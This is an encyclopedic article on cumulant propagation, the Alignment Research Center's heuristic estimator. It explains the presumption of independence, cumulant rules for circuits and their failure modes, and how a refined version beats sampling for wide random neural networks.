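# Cumulant propagation: the Alignment Research Center's example of a heuristic estimator for neural networks

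## Heuristic estimators, the presumption of independence and cumulants

Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of a circuit or neural network from its definition, without running it on sample inputs. It carries a short statistical summary of the intermediate values through the computation and sets every interaction outside that summary to zero. The method comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) presents it in an appendix to illustrate a wider programme for reasoning about quantities too hard to calculate, and calls it inadequate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that a refined version outperforms random sampling on wide networks with random weights.

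The problem is to find the average output of a circuit on random inputs. A circuit is a fixed list of simple operations, each acting on the inputs or on earlier results. A neural network is a large circuit built from matrix multiplications and a simple non-linear function. Its average loss, the error score that training reduces, is one such average. Another is the probability of a failure, which is the average of an output that equals 1 when the failure happens and 0 otherwise. A circuit with 256 binary inputs has 2^256 possible combinations of input values, too many to check one by one, and the exact calculation is usually infeasible for neural networks too.

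### Monte Carlo sampling

The usual solution is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N random inputs, running the network on each, and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, whatever the input dimension, which makes sampling very hard to improve on as a general-purpose method. But the typical error shrinks only with the square root of N, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. In a network with n neurons per layer, each run takes on the order of n² operations per layer.

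Sampling is bad at estimating the probabilities of rare events. If an event has probability p, then N independent runs miss it entirely with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 37 per cent when p = 1/N. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, said of AI systems in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan that a million runs without a catastrophe show only that the rate is not much above one in a million. They cannot distinguish a rate of one in a billion from zero. Even when the event does appear in the sample, the relative error is about 1/√(pN), so measuring a one-in-a-million probability to within 10 per cent takes a hundred million runs. Christiano and colleagues note that distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, although for many circuits a short argument about their structure is enough.

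### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument needs a rule for combining quantities whose relation nobody has worked out. The 2022 paper adopts one that number theorists have long used. When they know nothing about how X and Y are related, they guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average, and revise the guess if they find a relation. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call the rule the presumption of independence and don't claim that it is new. The mathematician Terence Tao had described essentially the same rule in a 2012 blog post.

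Their leading example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. It is extraordinarily hard to calculate how often both are prime. If we presume independence, the probability is 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This number grows without limit, so the heuristic suggests that the conjecture is true, but it is still unproven. In 2013 Yitang Zhang gave the first proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, in his case 70 million. In early September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 reduced that distance to 186, according to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026).

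The same argument applied to x and x + 1 again gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² prime pairs, and so infinitely many in all. This is wrong because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Accounting for this correlation leaves only one pair, 2 and 3.

For twin primes, the known correlations change the estimate far less. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Independence gives a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 3, but the true share is 1/3, so the correction factor is 3/4. Larger primes contribute factors increasingly close to 1. Multiplied together, the corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Christiano and colleagues would regard any further large revision as a major surprise in number theory, but without a proof nobody can exclude one.

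They therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance. The rule predicts roughly one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four, which is somewhat high but no reason to reject the rule. The other is the possibility that someone will notice a relation so far overlooked, which the rule's probabilities don't include. For example, the rule gave a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, even though one number in each pair is even.

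The presumption of independence can mislead. For a³ + b³ = c³, it predicts infinitely many, thinly spread solutions in positive whole numbers, but there are none, because an algebraic identity ties the large solutions to small ones that do not exist. It also predicts sparse solutions for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved that solutions exist, disproving a conjecture Euler made in 1769. From a random sample of Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They add that the figure deserves little weight, since they were judging their own arguments with no formal standard of validity.

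The rule also applies to circuits. SHA-256 is a widely used cryptographic function that outputs 256 bits. If we presume that the inputs to each of its operations are independent, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A given input then produces all zeros with probability 2^−256, and at least one of the 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs does so with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. No feasible amount of sampling could test either estimate.

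### Heuristic estimators

The aim of the 2022 paper was to ask what a formal version of this informal reasoning would look like. The analogy is with a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and outputs "true", "false" or, if the proof is invalid, a question mark. A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and always outputs a number, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which is its best guess for X given those arguments. Even with no arguments, it must return a default estimate. One valid proof settles a question, but further heuristic arguments can change an estimate, so the estimator has to combine several of them, even when they push the estimate in opposite directions.

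In a 2024 research update, ARC gave the toy example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 through 120. With no arguments, a sensible estimate is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. An argument that computes the digit for √101, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument that computes the digit for √102, which is 4, lowers it back to 90.

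The definition by itself excludes very little. Monte Carlo sampling qualifies, although ARC mainly wants estimators that deduce their answers from a circuit's structure. A program that outputs the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds on X also qualifies, but its estimates can be inconsistent with each other. If A and B are bits so complicated that nobody can prove anything about their values, the program estimates AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 1/2 each. These estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0.

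To rule out behaviour like this, Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant c is c.
2. Estimates are linear: given the same arguments, Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y).
3. The estimator respects proofs. For any proof that X ≥ 0 there is a corresponding argument, and once the estimator has that argument its estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments it receives.
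4. An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate where it was.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because "irrelevant" and "no reason to think" have no agreed definition. In 2022 the three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not think the six would be enough to make an estimator reasonable. Cumulant propagation has all of them except respect for proofs.

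No estimator can guarantee that a valid argument will always bring the estimate closer to the truth, so this is not a seventh demand. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with a default estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 rightly moves the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

ARC later tried to add another property to the list. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected for any it could predict. They found no satisfactory way to make this precise. In an update on the work, ARC lists linearity and respect for proofs as the two properties that have held up, and concedes that some estimators have both and still behave unreasonably.

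### Cumulants

The presumption of independence, as stated so far, covers only two quantities with no known relation. It does not cover estimating the average of the product XYZ when the relation between each pair of X, Y and Z is known. Christiano and colleagues considered this kind of generalisation the largest obstacle to formalising heuristic arguments, and their provisional answer uses *cumulants*.

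The average of a product, such as E[XY] or E[X⁴], is a *moment*. A cumulant, written κ, is the part of a joint moment that lower-order interactions do not account for. Its definition runs through partitions, the ways of splitting a set of variables into non-overlapping groups:

E[X₁X₂⋯Xₙ] = the sum, over all partitions of the n variables, of the product of the cumulants of the groups

Solving this formula one order at a time gives the cumulants. A single variable has one partition, so κ(X) = E[X], the mean. Two variables have two partitions, together or apart, so E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y), which makes κ(X, Y) the covariance. Three variables have five:

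E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

The third cumulant is therefore what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting everything that the means and covariances contribute:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z]

Moments and cumulants of the same order can differ a lot. A standard Gaussian variable, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, has a fourth moment of 3. When the formula is applied to four copies of this variable, every partition with a group of one drops out because the mean is 0. The remaining partitions are the single group of four, which contributes κ₄, and the three ways of forming two pairs, which contribute 1 × 1 each. Hence 3 = κ₄ + 3, and the fourth cumulant κ₄ is 0. A fair coin with values +1 and −1 also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth power is always 1, so its fourth cumulant is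 1 − 3 = −2. For a single Gaussian variable or several jointly Gaussian ones, all cumulants above order two are 0. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the higher cumulants as a measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

Covariances can miss a dependence between variables. Let X and Y be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let Z = XY. All three means are 0. The covariance of X and Y is 0 because the coins are independent. The covariance of X and Z is E[X · XY] = E[Y] = 0, since X² is always 1, and the covariance of Y and Z is 0 for the same reason. Any two of the three variables are also independent. But XYZ = X²Y² is always 1, so E[XYZ] = 1. Since the means and covariances are all 0, the third cumulant is also 1, and it captures the dependence that the covariances miss.

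Setting an unknown cumulant to zero extends the presumption of independence to any number of variables. At order two, κ(X, Y) = 0 turns the partition formula back into E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. At order three, κ(X, Y, Z) = 0 gives a guess that uses everything known about the pairs:

E[XYZ] ≈ Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + E[X]E[Y]E[Z]

This is exact if the three variables are jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues recommend the default as better than nothing, but say they do not believe it is the correct one. An obvious alternative is maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. If those facts are the means and all the covariances, that distribution is the Gaussian, so the two rules agree. But maximum entropy has its own problems on circuits. In the interview with Filan, Xu described adding an AND gate with an unused output to a circuit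 with two input wires. The AND of two independent fair bits equals 1 only a quarter of the time. A rule that pushes every wire towards an even chance will therefore raise each input's probability of being 1 above one half and correlate the inputs, even though the gate has no effect on them.

Cumulants are assumed to be zero unless they are computed, so an argument can simply be a list of the cumulants to compute. For the three coins, a list of only the means and covariances gives an estimate of 0 for E[XYZ]. Adding the joint cumulant of X, Y and Z to the list changes the estimate to 1.

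## How cumulant propagation works on circuits, and where it contradicts itself

Estimating a circuit's output from cumulants requires rules for carrying them through the circuit's operations. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues work out these rules for *arithmetic circuits*, in which every node holds a real number. Each node is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the task is to estimate the average value of the last node. The algorithm visits the nodes in order and computes each node's statistics from those of earlier nodes.

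### Mean and covariance propagation

Mean propagation, the simplest version, stores one number per node, its estimated mean. A constant c has mean c and an input has mean 0. For a sum, it adds the two means, which introduces no error. For a product, it multiplies them. This step is the presumption of independence, and it is right only if the two factors are uncorrelated. It fails even for the square of a single input z, where it estimates 0 × 0 = 0 but the true mean is 1.

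Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of every node and the covariance of every pair. In the rules below, u and v are the two nodes that feed a gate, y is any other earlier node, and μ is a mean.

| New node | Mean | Covariance with y | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant c | c | 0 | 0 |
| input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u + v | μᵤ + μᵥ | Cov(u, y) + Cov(v, y) | Var(u) + 2Cov(u, v) + Var(v) |
| uv | μᵤμᵥ + Cov(u, v) | μᵥCov(u, y) + μᵤCov(v, y) | Cov(u, v)² + 2μᵤμᵥCov(u, v) + Var(u)Var(v) + μᵥ²Var(u) + μᵤ²Var(v) |

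The covariance rule for products also applies when y is u or v. The mean of a product is exact as long as the covariance of u and v is exact. The covariance of uv with y is harder to compute because it depends on how the three variables interact, which their covariances don't determine. The algorithm treats the three as jointly Gaussian because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, nobody can say in advance whether a departure from this assumption would raise or lower the estimate.

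In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the two factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation gives 0. But both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is Var(z₂) = 1, and covariance propagation gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. This is the true mean, because the product expands to z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², and only z₂² has a non-zero mean.

### The general product rule

Most of the rules extend easily to cumulants of any order. The only non-zero cumulant of a constant is its mean, and the only non-zero cumulant of an input, alone or with other inputs, is its variance. Sums split: κ(u + v, y₁, …, yᵣ) = κ(u, y₁, …, yᵣ) + κ(v, y₁, …, yᵣ). Products need a longer rule:

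κ(uv, y₁, …, yᵣ) = κ(u, v, y₁, …, yᵣ) + the sum of κ(u, S)κ(v, T), over all ways of dividing y₁, …, yᵣ into two groups S and T, either of which may be empty

The rule follows from applying the partition formula twice to the same moment, E[uvy₁⋯yᵣ], once with uv as a single variable and once with u and v as separate ones. For r = 0, the two expansions give κ(uv) = κ(u, v) + κ(u)κ(v), which is the rule. For larger r, we sort the terms of both expansions by which y's share a group with uv, or with u or v. The y's left over contribute their joint moment, which is the same factor in both expansions. If the rule already holds for fewer than r of the y's, all the terms with some y left over cancel. Only κ(uv, y₁, …, yᵣ) remains in the first expansion. The second keeps the term where u and v share one group with all the y's, which is the first term of the rule, and the terms where u and v are in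 separate groups that split the y's between them, which make up the sum.

For a single y, the rule is κ(uv, y) = κ(u, v, y) + κ(u)κ(v, y) + κ(u, y)κ(v). Setting the third cumulant to zero gives the covariance rule in the table. The variance rule comes from expanding both copies of the product in κ(uv, uv) and dropping all cumulants above order two.

In the 2022 paper's pseudocode, the two factors of a product are x_a and x_b, but x_a appears in both halves of the final sum. One of these must be a slip for x_b, because as printed the mean of the product would be κ(x_a, x_b) + κ(x_a)², which does not depend on the mean of x_b.

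### Choosing which cumulants to track

Tracking covariances does not always give the correct mean. Let a = z₁z₂ and b = a·z₁, and let the output be b·z₂ = z₁²z₂², which has a true mean of 1. Covariance propagation correctly gives a a mean of 0 and no correlation with either input, and so correctly gives b a mean of 0. But the rule in the table then incorrectly gives the covariance of b with z₂ as Cov(a, z₂)E[z₁] + Cov(z₁, z₂)E[a] = 0, so the estimate for the output is also 0.

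The missing cumulant is the third cumulant of a, z₁ and z₂. By the product rule, κ(a, z₁, z₂) = κ(z₁, z₁)κ(z₂, z₂) = 1 × 1 = 1, because all the other terms are 0. The covariance of b and z₂ is then κ(a, z₁, z₂) + 0 = 1, so the mean of the output is also 1.

Covariance propagation can even do worse than always guessing 0. For example, if we subtract this circuit's output from that of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the true mean of the difference is 0, but covariance propagation estimates 1.

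The argument π is the list of cumulants for the algorithm to compute. For the output b·z₂, five of the circuit's 55 cumulants up to order three are enough: the variances of z₁ and z₂, κ(a, z₁, z₂), κ(b, z₂) and the mean of the output. If several people supply arguments, the algorithm merges their lists, so repetition and order don't affect the result.

Using a short list of cumulants saves more time at higher orders. For covariances on a circuit of m nodes, it reduces the running time from about m² to about m. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues estimate that the running time is roughly the square of the length of the list, while computing without a short list can take exponential time. Suppose a circuit multiplies twenty inputs together and then multiplies the result by each input again. Its output has mean 1, and finding this by the rules above requires a cumulant of order 21.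 There are about 10¹⁹ cumulants up to that order, but a list of 59 is enough. The estimator only processes the arguments it receives, so somebody still has to find the list.

How well cumulant propagation works on realistic circuits was an open question in 2022. Christiano and colleagues report, without giving figures, that they tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that its estimates were often much more reasonable than those from means alone. They also say that higher cumulants kept improving the estimates but took more computation.

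### Negative estimates for squares

Cumulant propagation fails to respect even very simple proofs. It often estimates the average of a square as a negative number, although a one-line proof shows that a square is never negative.

Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, that Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and that Cov(X, Z) is not on the list. Expanding the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z)

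Setting the unknown covariance to its default of 0 gives an estimate of −1.2, but no three variables can have these covariances. If X and Z each have a covariance of 0.9 with Y, their own covariance must be at least 0.62. Maximum entropy would set it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of +0.42.

Longer chains make the error larger. Take m variables of variance 1 in which each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9, and add them up with alternating signs. If the algorithm tracks only the covariances between neighbours, it estimates the variance of the total as m − 1.8(m − 1), which is −2.2 for five variables and keeps falling as m grows. The maximum-entropy guess for the covariance of two variables k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ, which gives a total variance of about +1.06 for five variables. Christiano and colleagues could compute this guess in linear time for chains and for tree-shaped patterns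 of known covariances, but did not know whether the method generalises. At order two, the algorithm can also avoid the error by tracking every covariance, which is slower.

No such remedy is known for higher orders. Suppose that X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0, and that the algorithm does not track the sixth. The fourth moment is 3 + 100 = 103. With the sixth cumulant set to 0, the sixth moment is 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515. Then

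E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085

The paper prints −8,485 because it uses 100 as the fourth moment rather than 103. The default value is again impossible, so the algorithm goes wrong even though it has every cumulant up to order five. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[X⁴]² is at most E[X²]E[X⁶], so the sixth moment must be at least 103² = 10,609 and the sixth cumulant at least 9,094.

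Choosing the maximum-entropy distribution doesn't help here. Consider a variable that is standard Gaussian with probability 1 − ε and otherwise lies near ±(100/ε)^(1/4). The rare values add about 100 to the fourth moment however small ε is. As ε shrinks, the entropy approaches that of the standard Gaussian, the highest possible for a variance of 1, while the sixth moment and sixth cumulant grow without limit. No distribution that meets the constraints reaches this entropy, because only the Gaussian does and its fourth cumulant is 0. In some related problems with several variables a maximum-entropy distribution does exist, but the Alignment Research Center knew no way to approximate its answer in polynomial time.

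Christiano and colleagues find it highly unsatisfying to round negative estimates of squares up to 0. Rounding discards whatever information went into the estimate. It also gives the lowest possible value, and an average of 0 for (X − 2Y + Z)² would mean that X − 2Y + Z is always exactly 0. In effect, rounding assumes that the uncomputed terms happen to cancel the computed ones. A simple version of rounding also breaks linearity, since the estimates for the separate terms of the expanded square would still add up to −1.2 while the estimate for the square itself was 0.

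They also decline to ignore the troublesome cumulants. If A, B, C and D have mean 0 and Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1, and nothing else is known, cumulant propagation estimates E[ABCD] as 1. An estimator that returned 0 instead would discard evidence about the product, and it is hard to see where it could stop discarding evidence.

In boolean circuits, the fault produces impossible probabilities. Writing AND as multiplication and NOT as 1 − x turns a boolean circuit into an arithmetic one, whose mean output is the probability of a 1. Let A, B and C be bits that each equal 1 half the time, and let B agree with each of the other two 95 per cent of the time. The formula B + AC − AB − BC equals 1 when B differs from both A and C, and 0 otherwise. If the list omits the covariance of A and C, the estimated probability that B differs from both is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.475 − 0.475 = −0.2, but the true probability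 is between 0 and 0.05. Christiano and colleagues believe that such estimates and negative squares are closely connected.

Requiring an estimator to stay between 0 and 1 may be too much to ask. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), shows that no polynomial-time estimator for boolean circuits can guarantee this while also satisfying linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP. If P = PP, an efficient program could always tell whether most inputs make a circuit output 1, which few theorists believe. Neyman would give up the guarantee and keep the other two properties.

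The permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus, raises the same difficulty. The permanent of a covariance matrix is provably non-negative, but the sum of only some of its terms can be negative. The 2022 paper gives no efficient estimator that handles this well in general.

### Attempts at a better estimator

An estimator for boolean circuits can have both linearity and respect for proofs. Neyman lists the constraints that these properties impose on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find numbers that satisfy them. But this estimator has a different flaw, because arguments that contain no information can change its estimates.

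In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues hoped to rule out such algorithms with their *principle of unpredictable errors*, the demand that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. To state it formally, let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a part of it. Then the estimate, given only Π′, of what the estimator would output given all of Π should equal its present estimate:

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′)

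In ARC's example of the sixth digits of square roots, an estimator given only the digit of √101 estimates 90.5. It should also estimate that its answer would be 90.5 if it were given the digit of √102 as well. A companion requirement, *error orthogonality*, is that the estimator should estimate zero correlation between its error and any estimate it makes from a subset of the same arguments.

Both requirements concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer could satisfy the equation above by adding a special case that recognises such questions and returns the current estimate. The requirements also don't help determine the answer to any simple question, because even their simplest instance contains the estimator's own code.

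ARC therefore tried a version that refers only to actual errors. It calls an estimator *accurate* with respect to a predictor if, over a chosen distribution of problems, the estimator's errors are uncorrelated with the predictor, meaning that error times predictor averages 0. Suppose each problem is to estimate a sum 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and the estimator always answers 3c₂. Its error, 2c₁, averages 0, but 2c₁ × c₁ averages 2, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁, and adding a multiple of c₁ would improve it. In principle, linear regression can merge any set of estimates into one that is accurate with respect to all of them.

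This approach ran into trouble on a problem central to cumulant propagation, computing the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0. The partition formula gives this average as a sum over all the ways to pair up the variables, of which there are 3 for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty. An argument can pick out a set of pairings whose total is easy to compute, even when the set is very large. But merging two such totals by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. The 2024 paper proves that counting these shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The paper also gives an approximate method, but its running time can become exponential when the totals overlap almost completely.

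Negative estimates arise again with permanents, where regression on three simple estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix, sometimes gives a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate avoids this, but the result is not accurate in the required sense. The authors therefore abandoned accuracy as a version of their principle, and the paper does not repair cumulant propagation.

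*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes a narrower class of methods that includes covariance propagation. A *deduction–projection estimator* alternates between deduction, which carries out a piece of the computation exactly, and projection, which replaces the result, which may be very complicated, with the closest member of a simpler family. In covariance propagation, that family is the Gaussian distributions. The algorithm applies one operation of the network to a Gaussian, then replaces the resulting distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances.

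This interpretation explains why covariance propagation never gives a negative estimate for the average of a square when it tracks every covariance. Each intermediate state is a genuine distribution, so the average of a square cannot be negative. But Gabriel Wu notes that cumulant propagation beyond order two has no such neat interpretation. A theorem that Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in the 1930s may explain why. It states that if all the cumulants of a variable vanish beyond some order, the variable must be Gaussian. So if an algorithm keeps a non-zero fourth cumulant and sets all higher ones to zero, no distribution has the cumulants it is tracking.

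Projecting onto a richer family of real distributions, such as the mixtures of Gaussians that Wu mentions, would avoid this fault. But the choice of family and projection then takes the place of the argument π, so the insight is built into the algorithm and nobody can add to it later. Wu's framework therefore avoids the fault in particular cases but does not provide the general estimator sought in the 2022 paper.

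The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* uses the term more loosely. In that paper, the projection step of cumulant propagation drops the terms that matter least relative to the compute they need, whether or not a distribution fits the remaining terms. ARC applied the same two steps to averages of long products, multiplying in one factor at a time and keeping the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors. The method roughly matched or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating the probability that every neuron in a random layer is active and at counting the solutions of random logical formulas. It fell further behind sampling on permanents.

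ARC judges these estimators by their squared error, averaged over random instances of a problem. By that standard, an impossible estimate is no worse than a possible one that is equally far from the truth. Wu and colleagues use the same standard for wide neural networks, where the estimate only has to be accurate on average over random weights.

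## Cumulant propagation in wide random neural networks

Wu and colleagues apply cumulant propagation to *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a non-linear activation function applied to each neuron. Their networks have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is the width and L the depth. The activation function is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training a ReLU network. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Given the weights and a tolerance ε, the algorithm must estimate the mean of each output with an expected squared error of order ε².

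The average is over the inputs to one particular network. Most theory of wide random networks instead describes how the output for a fixed input varies with the choice of weights. Averaging over weights would be useless here because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the mean output over all networks is 0. An estimator has to use the actual weights to do better than always answering 0, although its score is averaged over networks.

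At this scale of weights, the output of a single run has a variance of order 1, so sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, or n²/ε² operations at fixed depth.

### Why width helps

Each neuron in a hidden layer receives a weighted sum of n values from the previous layer, with weights of size about 1/√n. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small and nearly independent terms is close to Gaussian, so its higher cumulants are small.

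A rough calculation shows how small the joint cumulants of different neurons are. If the neurons in one layer are independent, the joint cumulant of k different neurons' inputs in the next layer is a sum of n terms, one for each neuron in the earlier layer. Each term contains a product of k weights, of size n^(−k/2). The terms have random signs, so the sum is only about √n times as large as one term. This gives 1/√n for a covariance, 1/n for a third cumulant and n^(−3/2) for a fourth. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the largest ones it drops have size n^(−K/2), which suggests a squared error of order 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues obtain this rate, but only after correcting for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once.

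### One layer, step by step

The matrix step adds no error. If the values in a layer have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each variable in the cumulant. This is the rule for sums from the 2022 circuit algorithm, applied to a whole layer at once.

The activation step is harder because ReLU is neither a sum nor a product. The algorithm expands it in *Hermite polynomials*, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian:

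φ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1)/2 + c₃(z³ − 3z)/6 + …

Each coefficient cₖ is the average of the product of φ(z) and the k-th polynomial. For neurons with other means and variances, the algorithm shifts and rescales the polynomials to match.

For ReLU, c₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ ≈ 0.399. The coefficient c₀ is the mean of the output. The output's average square is 0.5, because the input's average square is 1 and ReLU sets the negative half of the distribution to zero. The output's variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

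Now take two jointly Gaussian neurons, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose covariance is ρ. The Hermite polynomials turn their covariance after ReLU into a power series:

Cov(φ(z₁), φ(z₂)) = c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2 + c₃²ρ³/6 + … ≈ 0.25ρ + 0.08ρ² + …

In a layer of width 256, ρ is typically about 1/16, so the second term is only 2 per cent of the first. The algorithm can therefore keep only the first term, which turns a small covariance ρ into about ρ/4. When the algorithm also tracks third and higher cumulants, the series gains a term for each way the incoming cumulants can link the neurons in question, and the algorithm again truncates the series.

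Much of the order-two method comes from earlier work. Frey and Hinton published formulas in 1999 for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other functions of a Gaussian input. Fischer and colleagues explained in 2022 how to propagate cumulants through MLPs with the same kind of expansion, but their implementation and error analysis focused on covariances. Wright and colleagues derived the covariance series above in 2024, and Kuang and Lin replaced it with exact calculations in 2026. Wu and colleagues extend the method to any order and analyse its error. According to their analysis, calculating the covariances between different neurons exactly would hardly improve the estimates for wide random networks.

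### When the same neuron appears twice

A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ = 1 and the later terms of the series are no longer small. The shortcut gives 0.25 for the variance after ReLU, but the true value is 0.341. Making the network wider does not help, because the estimate is 27 per cent too low for every neuron and the errors do not cancel. In the next layer, the estimated standard deviations are about 14 per cent too low, and so is the estimated mean after ReLU of any neuron whose input has mean 0.

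The algorithm fixes this by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For ReLU, the average of φ(z)² is 0.5, from which the algorithm gets the correct variance of 0.341. Wu and colleagues call the cumulants of such powers *power cumulants*. At higher orders, the product rule for circuits converts them back into ordinary cumulants. For example, κ(X, X, Y) = κ(X², Y) − 2E[X]Cov(X, Y), so the algorithm can estimate κ(X², Y) directly and avoid applying the poor approximation to a repeated X.

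Repeated neurons cause another problem when K is odd. With K = 3, the algorithm drops fourth cumulants. These have size n^(−3/2) for four different neurons, but κ(z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂) has size about 1/n because it contains products of squared weights, which are never negative and so don't cancel. Dropping it would leave a squared error of order 1/n² instead of 1/n³. Because the squared weights are all 2/n on average, one number per layer is enough to estimate these cumulants well. This is the *full trace*, the sum of κ(x_a, x_a, x_b, x_b) over all a and b. For K = 1, the corresponding number is the sum of the variances, so mean propagation for networks also carries an average variance, unlike the 2022 version for circuits.

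Wu and colleagues tested the two corrections by removing both. On networks with 4 hidden layers, the error then no longer fell as the width grew, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Running time and guarantees

A layer of n neurons has about n³ third cumulants, and multiplying them by the weight matrix takes about n⁴ operations. The basic algorithm takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations per layer in general. But the cumulants have a structure that makes it unnecessary to store them all. If the neurons after a ReLU step were independent, their only third cumulants would be n single-neuron ones, d₁, …, dₙ. After the next matrix step all n³ entries may be non-zero, yet each is a sum of the form

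κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) = Σₐ WᵢₐWⱼₐWₖₐdₐ

and the n² weights together with the n values of d are enough to recover any of them. The *factorised* version of the algorithm exploits a structure of this kind for every K of 3 or more. It gives the same estimates as the basic version in about n^K operations per layer. Its running time grows with the square of the depth, however, because each ReLU step adds a new contribution and the algorithm has to carry the old ones through all the remaining layers.

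The paper's two main theorems hold the depth fixed while the width n grows, and they require polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe that additional work would extend the proofs to general activation functions. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Under these conditions, the basic version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling up to a constant factor. If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the factorised version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling.

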